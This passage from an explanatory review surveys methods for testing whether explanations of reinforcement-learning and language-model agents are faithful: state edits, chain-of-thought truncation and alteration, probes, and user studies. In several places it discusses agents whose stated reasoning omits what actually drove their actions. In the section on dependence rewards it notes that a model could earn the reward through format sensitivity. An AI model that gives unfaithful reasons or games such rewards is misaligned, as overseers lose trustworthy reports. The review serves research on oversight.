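Accuracy on the next five actions generally fell less for predictors that had the planners' own plans than for those that relied on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. This makes sense because a planner with a bad model still acts on the plans it makes with that model. An outside simulation with the same errors shows DRC or IMPALA boards unlike any they encountered in training, so the agents may behave differently than in the real game. For the blue-square question, neither approach was consistently more robust. These results are less certain than those of the main experiment because the researchers trained only one agent of each type under these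 conditions, rather than three.

Predictors don't need access to the agent's network or a simulation either. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, describe another group's work on Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game. That group trained a network on recordings of an agent's play to predict its next moves, and people coordinated better with the agent when they were shown the predictions. Because the predictions came from recorded behaviour, they provide little evidence of how the agent chose its moves.

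### Testing saliency maps with edited games

Forecasts of ordinary play cover only the situations that arise in it. Many explanations also imply what the agent would do in other situations. If an agent pushes a box aside because there is a second box behind it, the agent should act differently when the second box is gone. A state edit tests this by changing the situation and running the agent from the edited state.

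One early use of state edits was to test researchers' interpretations of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims treated a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence.

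Making a saliency map already involves changing the input, for instance by blurring a patch of the screen. But a blurred patch may not correspond to any possible state of the game, and the network's response to it may be meaningless. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of two Atari games, Breakout and Amidar, in which they could move objects and change the score. They ran three tests:

- Breakout players can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting at the tunnel became weaker or stronger depending on the direction. It therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and not just on there being one.
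- Amidar is a maze game in which the agent avoids enemies. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player, as if the agent used the score to guide its route. Changing the score in four different ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed close to that of the normal game.
- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed to be highlighted more than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their highlighting.

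These results are good evidence that people can't read an agent's reasons from a saliency map alone, but they are less informative about what those reasons are. In the Breakout test, the researchers measured how the map changed but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at the moved tunnel. The Amidar score test did measure behaviour, and it shows that the displayed score affected how well the agent played. It doesn't show that the agent used the score to look up its route, since an unfamiliar score could also disrupt the network in other ways.

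Saliency maps can still suggest hypotheses. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how other researchers saw an agent play Ms. Pacman badly and used saliency maps to find that it was not attending to the ghosts. But the overview also notes that the maps explain a decision only from the current state and leave out the agent's plan or goal. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their use in reinforcement learning as still mainly exploratory and tries to make it more systematic.

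### Checking claims before giving an explanation

A language model can combine the output of several explanation tools into a fluent answer that repeats the tools' errors. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use state edits to correct and score such answers. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker tries to obtain diamonds, Item Hoarder collects as much as it can, and Pacifist avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a user's question. Ten questions ask why the policy does something, 11 ask what it would do if something changed, ten ask when it would take a certain action, and ten ask about its plan.

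Their method, called FAX, adds a check between drafting and answering:

1. A language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and drafts an answer.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims and identifies those that lack reliable support.
3. It tests each of these claims with up to three calls to tools that run the policy itself. For example, if the draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the model can remove the iron from the scene and see whether the policy still makes the pickaxe.
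4. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those that the tests couldn't settle.

To score an answer, the researchers use a separate language model call, the evaluator, to write five tests from it. Each test consists of a claim from the answer, an edit to the game state, and the action the claim implies the policy will take after the edit. The researchers then run the policy on each edited state. The score is the share of tests in which the policy takes the predicted action.

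| How the answer was produced | Score, all questions | Score, questions about the plan | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Fixed workflow without the check | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Fixed workflow with general reflection instead of the check | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
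| FAX | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

The reflection version controls for the effect of rewriting. It started from the same drafts as FAX, but the language model considered what to keep or change without running the policy. It scored about the same as the unchecked drafts. When Kim and colleagues scored the versions together, FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. This is strong evidence that rewriting alone didn't produce the gain. However, they didn't test a version that ran the policy equally often without aiming at particular claims, so some of the gain may come from having more information about the policy.

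The scores in the fluency column are a poor guide to how well an explanation predicts behaviour. A language model with no information from the tools wrote almost perfectly fluent answers, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were correct.

### Tests that each explanation sets for itself

The evaluator bases its tests on the answer, so different answers get different tests. An answer that covers only how Pacifist walks away from zombies may lead to five easy predictions. An answer about how Pacifist balances food, darkness and missing tools may lead to five hard ones and score lower, even though it is more informative. Kim and colleagues therefore also had a language model rate how informative each answer was. FAX and the unchecked workflow both scored 0.90, so FAX probably didn't gain from giving less informative answers. Using a fixed set of edited states for all answers would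 be fairer, and Kim and colleagues suggest adding one.

The check and the score also both involve editing the state. While checking a draft, FAX can observe how the policy responds to an edit and report that response in its answer. If the evaluator then proposes the same edit, FAX gets the point for repeating what it has already observed. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues addressed this by giving tests copied from the answer a weight of only 0.3. They describe no such discount for the Crafter score.

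The evaluator also adds noise because it writes new tests each time. The same FAX answers scored 0.46 in one evaluation and 0.40 in another. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 and the best alternative scored 0.17. FAX was ahead each time, but the absolute scores mean little outside this set-up. A score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements in the answers were true.

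A language model may also predict behaviour without using the explanation. In the experiment on tables, where a random answer would score 0.5, a language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX 0.70. The tasks were familiar enough that the model could predict much of what the classifiers did from general knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs on test items, half of which the classifier had got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Given the class names but no explanation or examples, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. Adding explanations usually did little to improve the scores.

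Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" let a sham explanation beat every genuine method merely by revealing which real name belonged to each label. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a sham as a baseline and testing more often on items that the classifier gets wrong. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent items would be positions where it makes an unexpected move, such as the puzzles in which Leela abandons a winning move. An evaluator who knows chess but not Leela would do badly at predicting these moves.

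The three Crafter policies are DQNs, networks that estimate the value of each action and have no built-in planner. A question such as "What is the model's future plan?" presupposes that the policy has a plan, which nobody had established. The scoring doesn't test this either, since each test compares a single action on an edited state. The score of 0.48 is evidence that FAX's answers often predicted the policies' immediate responses, but not that the policies had the plans described.

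### Why a state edit can't isolate a forecast

State edits do provide some evidence for the dependence claim. To see how much, let f(s) be the agent's forecast in situation s, and write its action as g(s, f(s)). The action can then depend on the situation directly, through the forecast, or both. Editing the situation from s to s′ compares

g(s, f(s)) with g(s′, f(s′)).

The dependence claim is about a different comparison,

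g(s, f(s)) with g(s, f′),

where f′ is another forecast for the same situation. A state edit changes the situation and the forecast together, so it can't show which of them changed the action.

In the corridor level, an agent pushes the near box aside instead of straight onto its target. If we remove the far box and its target, a planning agent no longer needs the corridor and should make the direct push. A reactive agent that had learned to push a box aside whenever another box lies behind it would do the same. The explanation "because it foresaw being cut off from the far box" therefore predicts the behaviour of both agents correctly, although it is true only of the planning agent.

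An unchanged action is more informative. If the agent still pushes the near box aside when the corridor is empty, the far box was probably not the reason. But the agent may instead have failed to update its forecast. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would not work well on agents with memory, and DRC has memory. It may keep following a route it worked out before the edit, as it did in two of the five levels where Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through. Restarting the level with the edited board avoids this problem but tests a new decision rather than the original one.

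We can also choose edits that simple rules are unlikely to handle. Suppose that, instead of removing the far box, we add one wall deep in the corridor so that the agent can no longer reach it. The squares around the near box stay the same, but the agent no longer has a reason to keep the corridor open. A rule based on nearby squares would give the same action as before, while an agent that works out routes should change its action. A change would still not prove that the agent had planned, since a more complex rule could produce it. To isolate the forecast, we have to change it inside the agent, either by rerunning MuZero's search with one value altered or by intervening on a network's activations.

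### Whether people can use the explanation

Explanations are meant for people, but few researchers in this field test them on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. Many user studies also rely on asking people whether they understood or liked an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with it. Their paper is a proposal without participants of its own. For people who are debugging an agent, it suggests these measures:

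| Measure | What people do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict one or more of the agent's next actions | Actions may be easy to guess, and they explain little in long tasks |
| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on how to define an agent's true sub-goal |
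| Counterfactual | Find a change to the situation that would change the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time | Answer any of these questions while the researchers time them | Times vary a lot for unrelated reasons |

A test can also exclude explanations it is meant to evaluate. If people have to predict the agent's next action, the explanation can't mention that action, even though users would normally want to know it. People could predict sub-goals instead, which are closest to what a plan contains. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine sub-goals, so researchers may have to label them by hand. People might then score well by agreeing with the researchers about what a sensible agent would do, regardless of what the agent represented.

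Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 participants. They trained DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman with four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a game position with an explanation of one agent's decision and picked the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

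| Explanation | Correct | Average rating of how well it helped them understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Description and graph of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The description of expected rewards comes from the reward lists discussed in the previous section. Its score depended heavily on one goal. Participants identified the agent trained to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

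Participants' opinions were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the statement of the next action almost as highly as the video, though their answers with it were little better than guessing. When they were very confident about an answer based on that statement, they were right only 21% of the time. The reward description got the lowest rating for understanding but led to the second-highest accuracy. An explanation can make people feel they understand an agent without helping them identify even its goal.

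The video's success also shows that people can do well on a goal test without any information about how the agent chose its actions. The video only records past behaviour, and people may have done well simply because they could watch the agent eat ghosts. The goals in the test are the rewards the researchers used in training, so people may easily recognise that an agent was trained to survive even if it avoids each ghost by reflex and never represents its own survival.

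Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, used recordings of agents playing MicroRTS, a small strategy game, to build graphs of how the numbers of different units affect one another. Eight experienced strategy players then predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got eight of eight answers right with the graphs, compared with four of eight when they could look back at earlier states and see how much each feature had contributed. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. They also say that the graphs are meant to be faithful to the agent's behaviour, not to its internal reasoning.

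In Fernandes and Sardinha's study, the explanations came from inside the agent but were poor forecasts. Participants played Overcooked-AI with an agent made up of a manager, which picks one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion, and a worker, which carries it out. The researchers turned the manager's choices into messages about what the agent was going to do. Of 38 participants, 14 got no messages, 14 read them and 10 heard them. Teams averaged 114 points with messages and 125 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none.

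One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another. The manager is reactive and chooses a new subtask at every time step, so each message correctly reported its current choice but sounded like a commitment. "I'm heading for the onions at the moment, but that may change" would have been more faithful than "I'm going to get an onion".

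## Testing the plans that language-model agents state

Some agents built on language models write out a plan or their reasons before they act. For example, a driving agent might write that it will slow down for a stop sign and then output a path for the car. This text is the agent's own explanation, and unlike an explanation written afterwards, it was available to the agent when it chose the action.

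It can still be unfaithful, because what the agent observes can affect its action directly as well as through the text. This allows two kinds of failure:

- The action may not depend on the text. The car might have braked because of the camera image, whatever the agent had written.
- The text may omit something that the action depended on. The car might have braked mainly because it was already slowing down, while the text mentions only the sign.

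Researchers test whether an agent's actions depend on its stated plan by changing the plan's text while keeping the observation fixed. They can also look for influences the plan omits by keeping the text fixed and changing something it doesn't mention. Most experiments so far have tested for dependence.

### Whether agents carry out their plans

The simplest check is to compare the plan with what the agent does next. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. The models then worked one step at a time with the plan in their prompt. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every step the program could score, in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

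Agents followed their stated plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, and followed longer plans less often. This is partly because a plan counts as followed only if the agent follows every step. An agent that followed each step 85% of the time would follow 61% of three-step plans but only 27% of eight-step plans.

A plan that an agent abandons is a poor predictor of its later actions, but it may still have determined the first one, as with the lines of play that MuZero drops. There is also evidence that plans in the prompt affect behaviour. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that giving an agent a poor plan hurt its performance more than giving it none. To find out whether a stated plan affected a particular action, researchers have to change the text of the plan and see whether the action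 changes.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak at about 13% of these points, for instance to correct a wrong date. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can decide with or without writing out its reasoning. They tested whether its decisions depend on the reasoning in three steps:

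1. Let the model reason in full and record its decision.
2. Cut the reasoning off halfway and ask for the decision again.
3. Replace the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and ask again.

Cutting half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions, but filler changed 40.3%. When Qwen3-8B doesn't reason at all, it speaks at 98.9% of the points where it should stay silent, and nearly all the changed decisions were changes to speaking, so much of the effect came from disrupting the reasoning format. The 27.7% figure alone would therefore overstate how many decisions depended on the missing half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points between the two conditions is a better measure of dependence on content, and it is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

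Cutting the reasoning halfway may underestimate the influence of the full text, because the decision seems to form late. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the decision from the model's activations and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "speak" case above a randomly chosen "silent" one. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes did little better than a classifier that saw only the conversation, which scored 0.63. At the end they scored 0.98, although the final probe may only be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written.

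Reasoning also changes the policy it is supposed to explain. With reasoning on, the model missed 57.9% of the points where it should have spoken, compared with 2.6% with reasoning off. Its written reasons therefore can't explain the decisions it makes when reasoning is off.

### Altering one step

Truncating the text can show that it affects the agent's action, but not that the agent does what the text describes. A more specific test is to change one statement in the text and see whether the action changes to match.

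In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives camera images and an instruction, writes a few sentences of reasoning, and outputs the arm's next ten movements. The researchers reversed one kind of statement at a time, for example changing "grasp" to "release", and ran the same 100 episodes under each condition.

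| Reasoning given to the robot | Tasks completed | Altered cases in which the gripper command changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Reversed: what it is holding | 87% | 26.7% |
| Reversed: which action to take | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The reasoning text affected the robot's movements, but reversing the intended action changed the gripper command no more often than deleting the reasoning. None of the edits detectably changed how closely the arm approached the target object. The differences in task success could be due to chance, and with only 100 episodes the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. These results are good evidence that the reasoning influenced the robot but did not direct it as the words suggest.

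Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a much larger effect in the same policy. They used ten tasks set in one scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
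| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot had a wrong instruction, researchers inserted correct reasoning, which raised success by 47.8 points and improved all ten tasks. The robot can therefore take its goal from the reasoning. But because the researchers inserted that reasoning, much as Bush and colleagues inserted routes into a Sokoban network, the result doesn't show how much the robot relies on its own reasoning when the instruction is correct.

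The drop from 97.3% to 76.5% is more informative about that. Some of the drop may be due to confusion, since many of the substituted names refer to objects that aren't in the scene. Trinh and colleagues watched five of these episodes. Two failed, and in both the robot acted on the object named in the altered reasoning.

In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a fixed type of goal leaves less for language to determine, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. This variation between tasks may explain much of the difference from Karnik and colleagues' results. A robot's actions can depend on its reasoning in one task and hardly at all in another, so a test of dependence should use the situation the explanation is about.

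Results for driving are mixed too. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to steer the reasoning of a driving policy, Alpamayo 1.5, towards statements that fit the scene, without changing the policy. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions on 300 difficult clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. They had selected clips where the unsteered policy did badly, so some of the improvement could have come from rerunning them. But choosing the best of four complete pieces of reasoning left collisions at 15.3%, so rerunning alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

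By contrast, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that driving policies with camera images or a record of their recent motion produced nearly identical paths for the same scene, whether researchers inserted reasons for braking hard, turning or accelerating. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning hardly affected the quality of planned paths, while removing data about the car's own state and its navigation made them much worse. If such a policy's reasoning mentions only the traffic, it omits much of what determined the path.

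### Comparing stated reasons with decoded ones

Another way to look for omissions is to compare the reason an agent gives with one decoded from its activations. Mendi and Bent used conversations with five types of reason to speak, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. They trained probes on cases where the model's stated reason matched the correct type, then applied them to 89 cases where the two differed.

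| When they read the activations | Probe matched the correct type | Probe matched the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| After the reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% |

After the reasoning, the model's activations contain information about the text it has just written. The probe may therefore match better at that point because it is detecting the written explanation, not because the model acted for its stated reason. The earlier probe avoids this problem, but the model may not have formed a reason by then. The labels were also unreliable, since two people who classified 120 explanations agreed on only 38% of them.

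Even a match before the reasoning would leave the dependence claim open, as with the decoded values that did not govern other agents' choices.

### Consistent reasoning in robot policies

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness from the agent's text and action, for example by checking whether a car that plans to yield slows down. Mechanistic faithfulness means the reasoning produces the action, so if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the agent's text, the car should turn right.

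Their driving policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short statement of the manoeuvre, then outputs a path. They define a mechanistically faithful policy as one in which each stage depends only on the one before:

observation → scene → justification → manoeuvre → path.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for a useful driving policy, because the words "turn right" don't contain enough information to steer through a particular junction. A more realistic requirement would have the text determine the manoeuvre and let the policy work out the details from the camera image.

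Behavioural faithfulness is easier to measure. Foutter and colleagues check the four links in this chain and whether the path fits the justification. They prove that, under their assumptions, a mechanistically faithful policy passes all five checks. But a policy can also pass them by choosing its path directly from the image and writing reasons that happen to fit.

A policy can also fail the checks even when its reasoning is faithful. Suppose a car mistakes a van in the next lane for one in its own lane, writes that the van is blocking the way, and brakes for that reason. The car fails a check because its description of the scene is false, but the reason it gave is the actual reason it braked.

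To train for consistency, the researchers built Pinocchio, a critic model that judges each of the five links. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of clear cases. They then trained copies of one driving policy with different rewards and tested them on about 20,000 new scenes.

| What the training rewarded | Average distance from the expert's path | Passed all five checks |
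|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reasoning that predicts the answer | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Reasoning that passes tests with swapped text | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini also scored the final test, so part of the gain in consistency may come from learning Gemini's particular standards. The researchers did not test whether changing the trained policy's text changed its path, so the result doesn't show greater mechanistic faithfulness.

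They also added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for each alternative. These counts are too small to show a real advantage.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent tried to train dependence directly. Their reward was

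r = C · (1 + 0.3D),

where C is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the one after truncated reasoning, and 0 if they are the same. They trained three models with this reward and three with a reward for correct decisions alone. The table shows how much more often filler changed a decision than truncation did.

| Training | Difference in each run, in percentage points |
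|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Correct decisions only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

None of the runs with the dependence reward exceeded the untrained model. They averaged higher than the runs rewarded only for correct decisions, but the latter varied so much that three runs of each can't establish a difference. With only one run of each, either reward could have looked better.

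The reward had the flaw that the filler test exposed, because D counts any change after truncation, including one caused by disrupting the format. A model could earn the bonus by becoming more sensitive to interruptions in its reasoning. It could also earn the bonus if the first half of its reasoning supported the wrong decision and the second half supported the right one. Subtracting the effect of filler would help with sensitivity to format but not with this reversal.

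Even a perfect measure of dependence would give a false reason a high score if that reason influenced the decision. Suppose the assistant tends to interrupt one speaker and has learned to write "the date is wrong" whenever that person talks. Its decision to speak could depend entirely on those words, so that deleting them would keep it silent. But the explanation would omit the speaker's identity, which caused the model to write those words. To detect this, researchers would have to change the speaker and the date separately and check which change affects the text and the decision.

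Foutter and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect such rewards to produce truthful reasons. Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer made the reasoning slightly less consistent than before training. Testing the policy with swapped text produced about the same consistency as rewarding an accurate path alone. Researchers have yet to show that training for dependence makes an agent's reasons more truthful, and in Mendi and Bent's experiment it didn't measurably increase their influence.

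### Plans that language models don't write down

A model may also plan without writing about it, so even an honest-looking text could omit the plan. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test for such planning. If the first line ends in "fright", the model has to end the second with a word such as "night", and it may or may not prepare for the rhyme before starting the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the final word of the second line an average of eight tokens (words or parts of words) ahead. In the largest models of all three families, the activations at the line break were much more informative about this word than those at the start of the second line.

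To test whether the models used this information, the researchers patched activations from a run whose first line ended in "fear" into a run whose first line ended in "fright", then checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". They did this for five pairs of words, with 20 completions each. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

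| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In the other 13 models, replacing it changed the rhyme in at most 7% of completions, even where the probes did well. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carried most of it. Replacing only what these heads passed from the last word to the line break changed 57% of rhymes, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations there at the best single layer.

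Activations from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. But the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the five word pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Other models may use the line break too. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that changing activations there could steer the rhyme in Gemma2 9B, a model Ma and Rui didn't test, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A model can also rhyme without preparing at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models detect when the second line is about to end and then retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows only that the model carries a rhyme forward, not that it represents a whole line or compares several endings.

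Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied how far ahead models plan and whether they keep track of alternatives. They trained small language models on specific tasks, compressed the models' activations into a limited set of codes, and measured the mutual information between codes,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

which shows how much knowing one code tells us about the other. It is zero if the two are independent.

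On text from an artificial grammar, the model's activations before it began writing were much less informative about later tokens than about earlier ones, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens ahead. When the model had to find a path through a network of points, the activations remained informative about later points. On short paths, they were more informative about the second point the model had to find than about the first, which would fit working backwards from the goal. The planning horizon measured this way therefore depends on the task.

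To look for alternatives, the researchers gave the models networks with two correct paths and one decoy. They then measured the mutual information between the activations and each of the two paths the model didn't choose, the other correct path and the decoy. For models trained in the usual way, it was 7.6 times as high for the correct path as for the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as high when they were long.

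This is evidence that the models retained information about alternatives, but not that they compared them. A model might mark every point that leads to the goal and then follow one of them without comparing whole paths. The results are only associations across many examples, so they can't show that an alternative affected a particular choice.

### When a language model explains another agent

A language model can also describe an agent that doesn't use language. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) outlines a method that turns a reinforcement learning agent's recorded experience into text and has a language model summarise the agent's strategy, goals and typical failures. The method summarises long records in stages and combines several drafts into one description. Admoni reports that the descriptions closely match experts' analyses and that users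 strongly prefer them to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour.

When a language model summarises another agent's recorded behaviour, truncating or altering the summary can't test its faithfulness, because the agent never reads it. If the language model writes that a Sokoban agent "plans to keep the corridor open", it has added a claim about how the agent makes decisions that recorded behaviour alone can't support.

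Admoni has also studied language models that explain their own decisions. This work estimates which parts of the input most affected a decision and which most affected its explanation, then compares the two. How well they matched was largely unrelated to how accurate the decisions were, and training could improve the match without making the model worse at its task. This measure could reveal an explanation that ignores an important input, but it is less useful for testing claims about foresight, because a planner and a reactive agent can rely on the same parts of a Sokoban board.

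## A complete test on a constructed example

No single test described so far can show that an agent acted because of what it foresaw, but together the tests come much closer. The example below applies them to one explanation, starting with its wording and ending with a verdict. The agents and their numbers are invented, and real findings appear only where a source is named.

### The fork

An agent in a simulated building has to reach a goal and can see the whole floor plan. It comes to a fork where the short route takes 8 steps and the long route takes 14. A shut door that the agent can't open blocks the short route after four steps. The agent takes the long route, and a user receives this explanation: "It took the long route because it foresaw that a shut door would stop it four steps along the short one."

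Three different agents could have made this move:

- Agent A searches ahead. It simulates both routes in a world model and takes the one with the higher value. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the long route is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 4.9. The short route would be worth 6.6 with the door open, but with the door shut it is worth 0.
- Agent B has learned the rule "door shut, go long" and otherwise takes the short route. It simulates nothing.
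- Agent C runs the same search as A and gets the same values, but a habit makes it go long whatever the search finds.

The explanation is faithful only to A. B never represents being stopped at the door. C represents this possibility and compares the two routes, so only the dependence claim is false for C. This is similar to the puzzles where Leela's last layers override its look-ahead.

Before testing the explanation, we have to decide what would count against it. Atrey and colleagues criticise explanations that nobody could refute, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver in a game but mistook it for an enemy, because it isn't clear what observation would rule out such a mistake. At the fork, "foresaw" implies at least three things that could turn out false. The agent should take the short route if the door is open, it should avoid that route if something else blocks it, and a false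 forecast of a blockage should make it take the long route.

### Forecasting the next moves

An observer who reads the explanation will predict that the agent turns onto the long route and stays on it, which is correct for all three agents. Playing out the short route also confirms that it ends at the door. The forecast claim is therefore true of A, B and C, so testing it can't tell them apart.

### Opening the door

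Next we open the door and run each agent again from the fork. An agent that is nearly undecided may switch to the short route after any change to the scene, so the switch rate alone would overstate the door's influence. As a control, we use a separate set of forks and open a second door that looks the same and is just as far away, but lies on neither route. The score is the switch rate after opening the first door, the claimed cause, minus the switch rate after opening the second.

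*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes a similar problem with tests of language models' written reasoning. Models that performed no better than chance could receive high unfaithfulness scores only because they were biased towards certain answers. The paper therefore recommends a normalised score.

Suppose that A switches at 170 of 200 forks when we open the door on its route, and at 12 of the separate 200 when we open the other door. Its score is

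170/200 − 12/200 = 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79.

To see how far chance could have moved this figure, we can use a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two language models. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of forks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

which is about 0.030 here. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.73 to 0.85.

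B gets the same counts because its rule also favours the short route when the door is open. Both agents choose with some randomness, so neither switches every time. C takes the long route at all 400 forks and scores 0. The result is evidence against the explanation for C but doesn't distinguish A from B.

The simple formula breaks down for C. With no switches in either set, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if 400 forks had proved that C never switches. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* describes a method that avoids this. It first calculates a Wilson interval for each rate, which stays sensible near 0 and 1. If l₁ is the lower limit for the first rate and u₂ the upper limit for the second, the lower limit of the difference is

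(p₁ − p₂) − 1.96 · √( l₁(1 − l₁)/n₁ + u₂(1 − u₂)/n₂ ),

and the upper limit uses u₁ and l₂ in the same way. This gives C an interval of −0.02 to 0.02 and A one of 0.72 to 0.84. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* reports that the statistician Newcombe compared eleven methods, mostly on small samples, and found that his own had better coverage than the simple ones. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true difference. For A the choice of method hardly matters, but for an agent that never switches it does.

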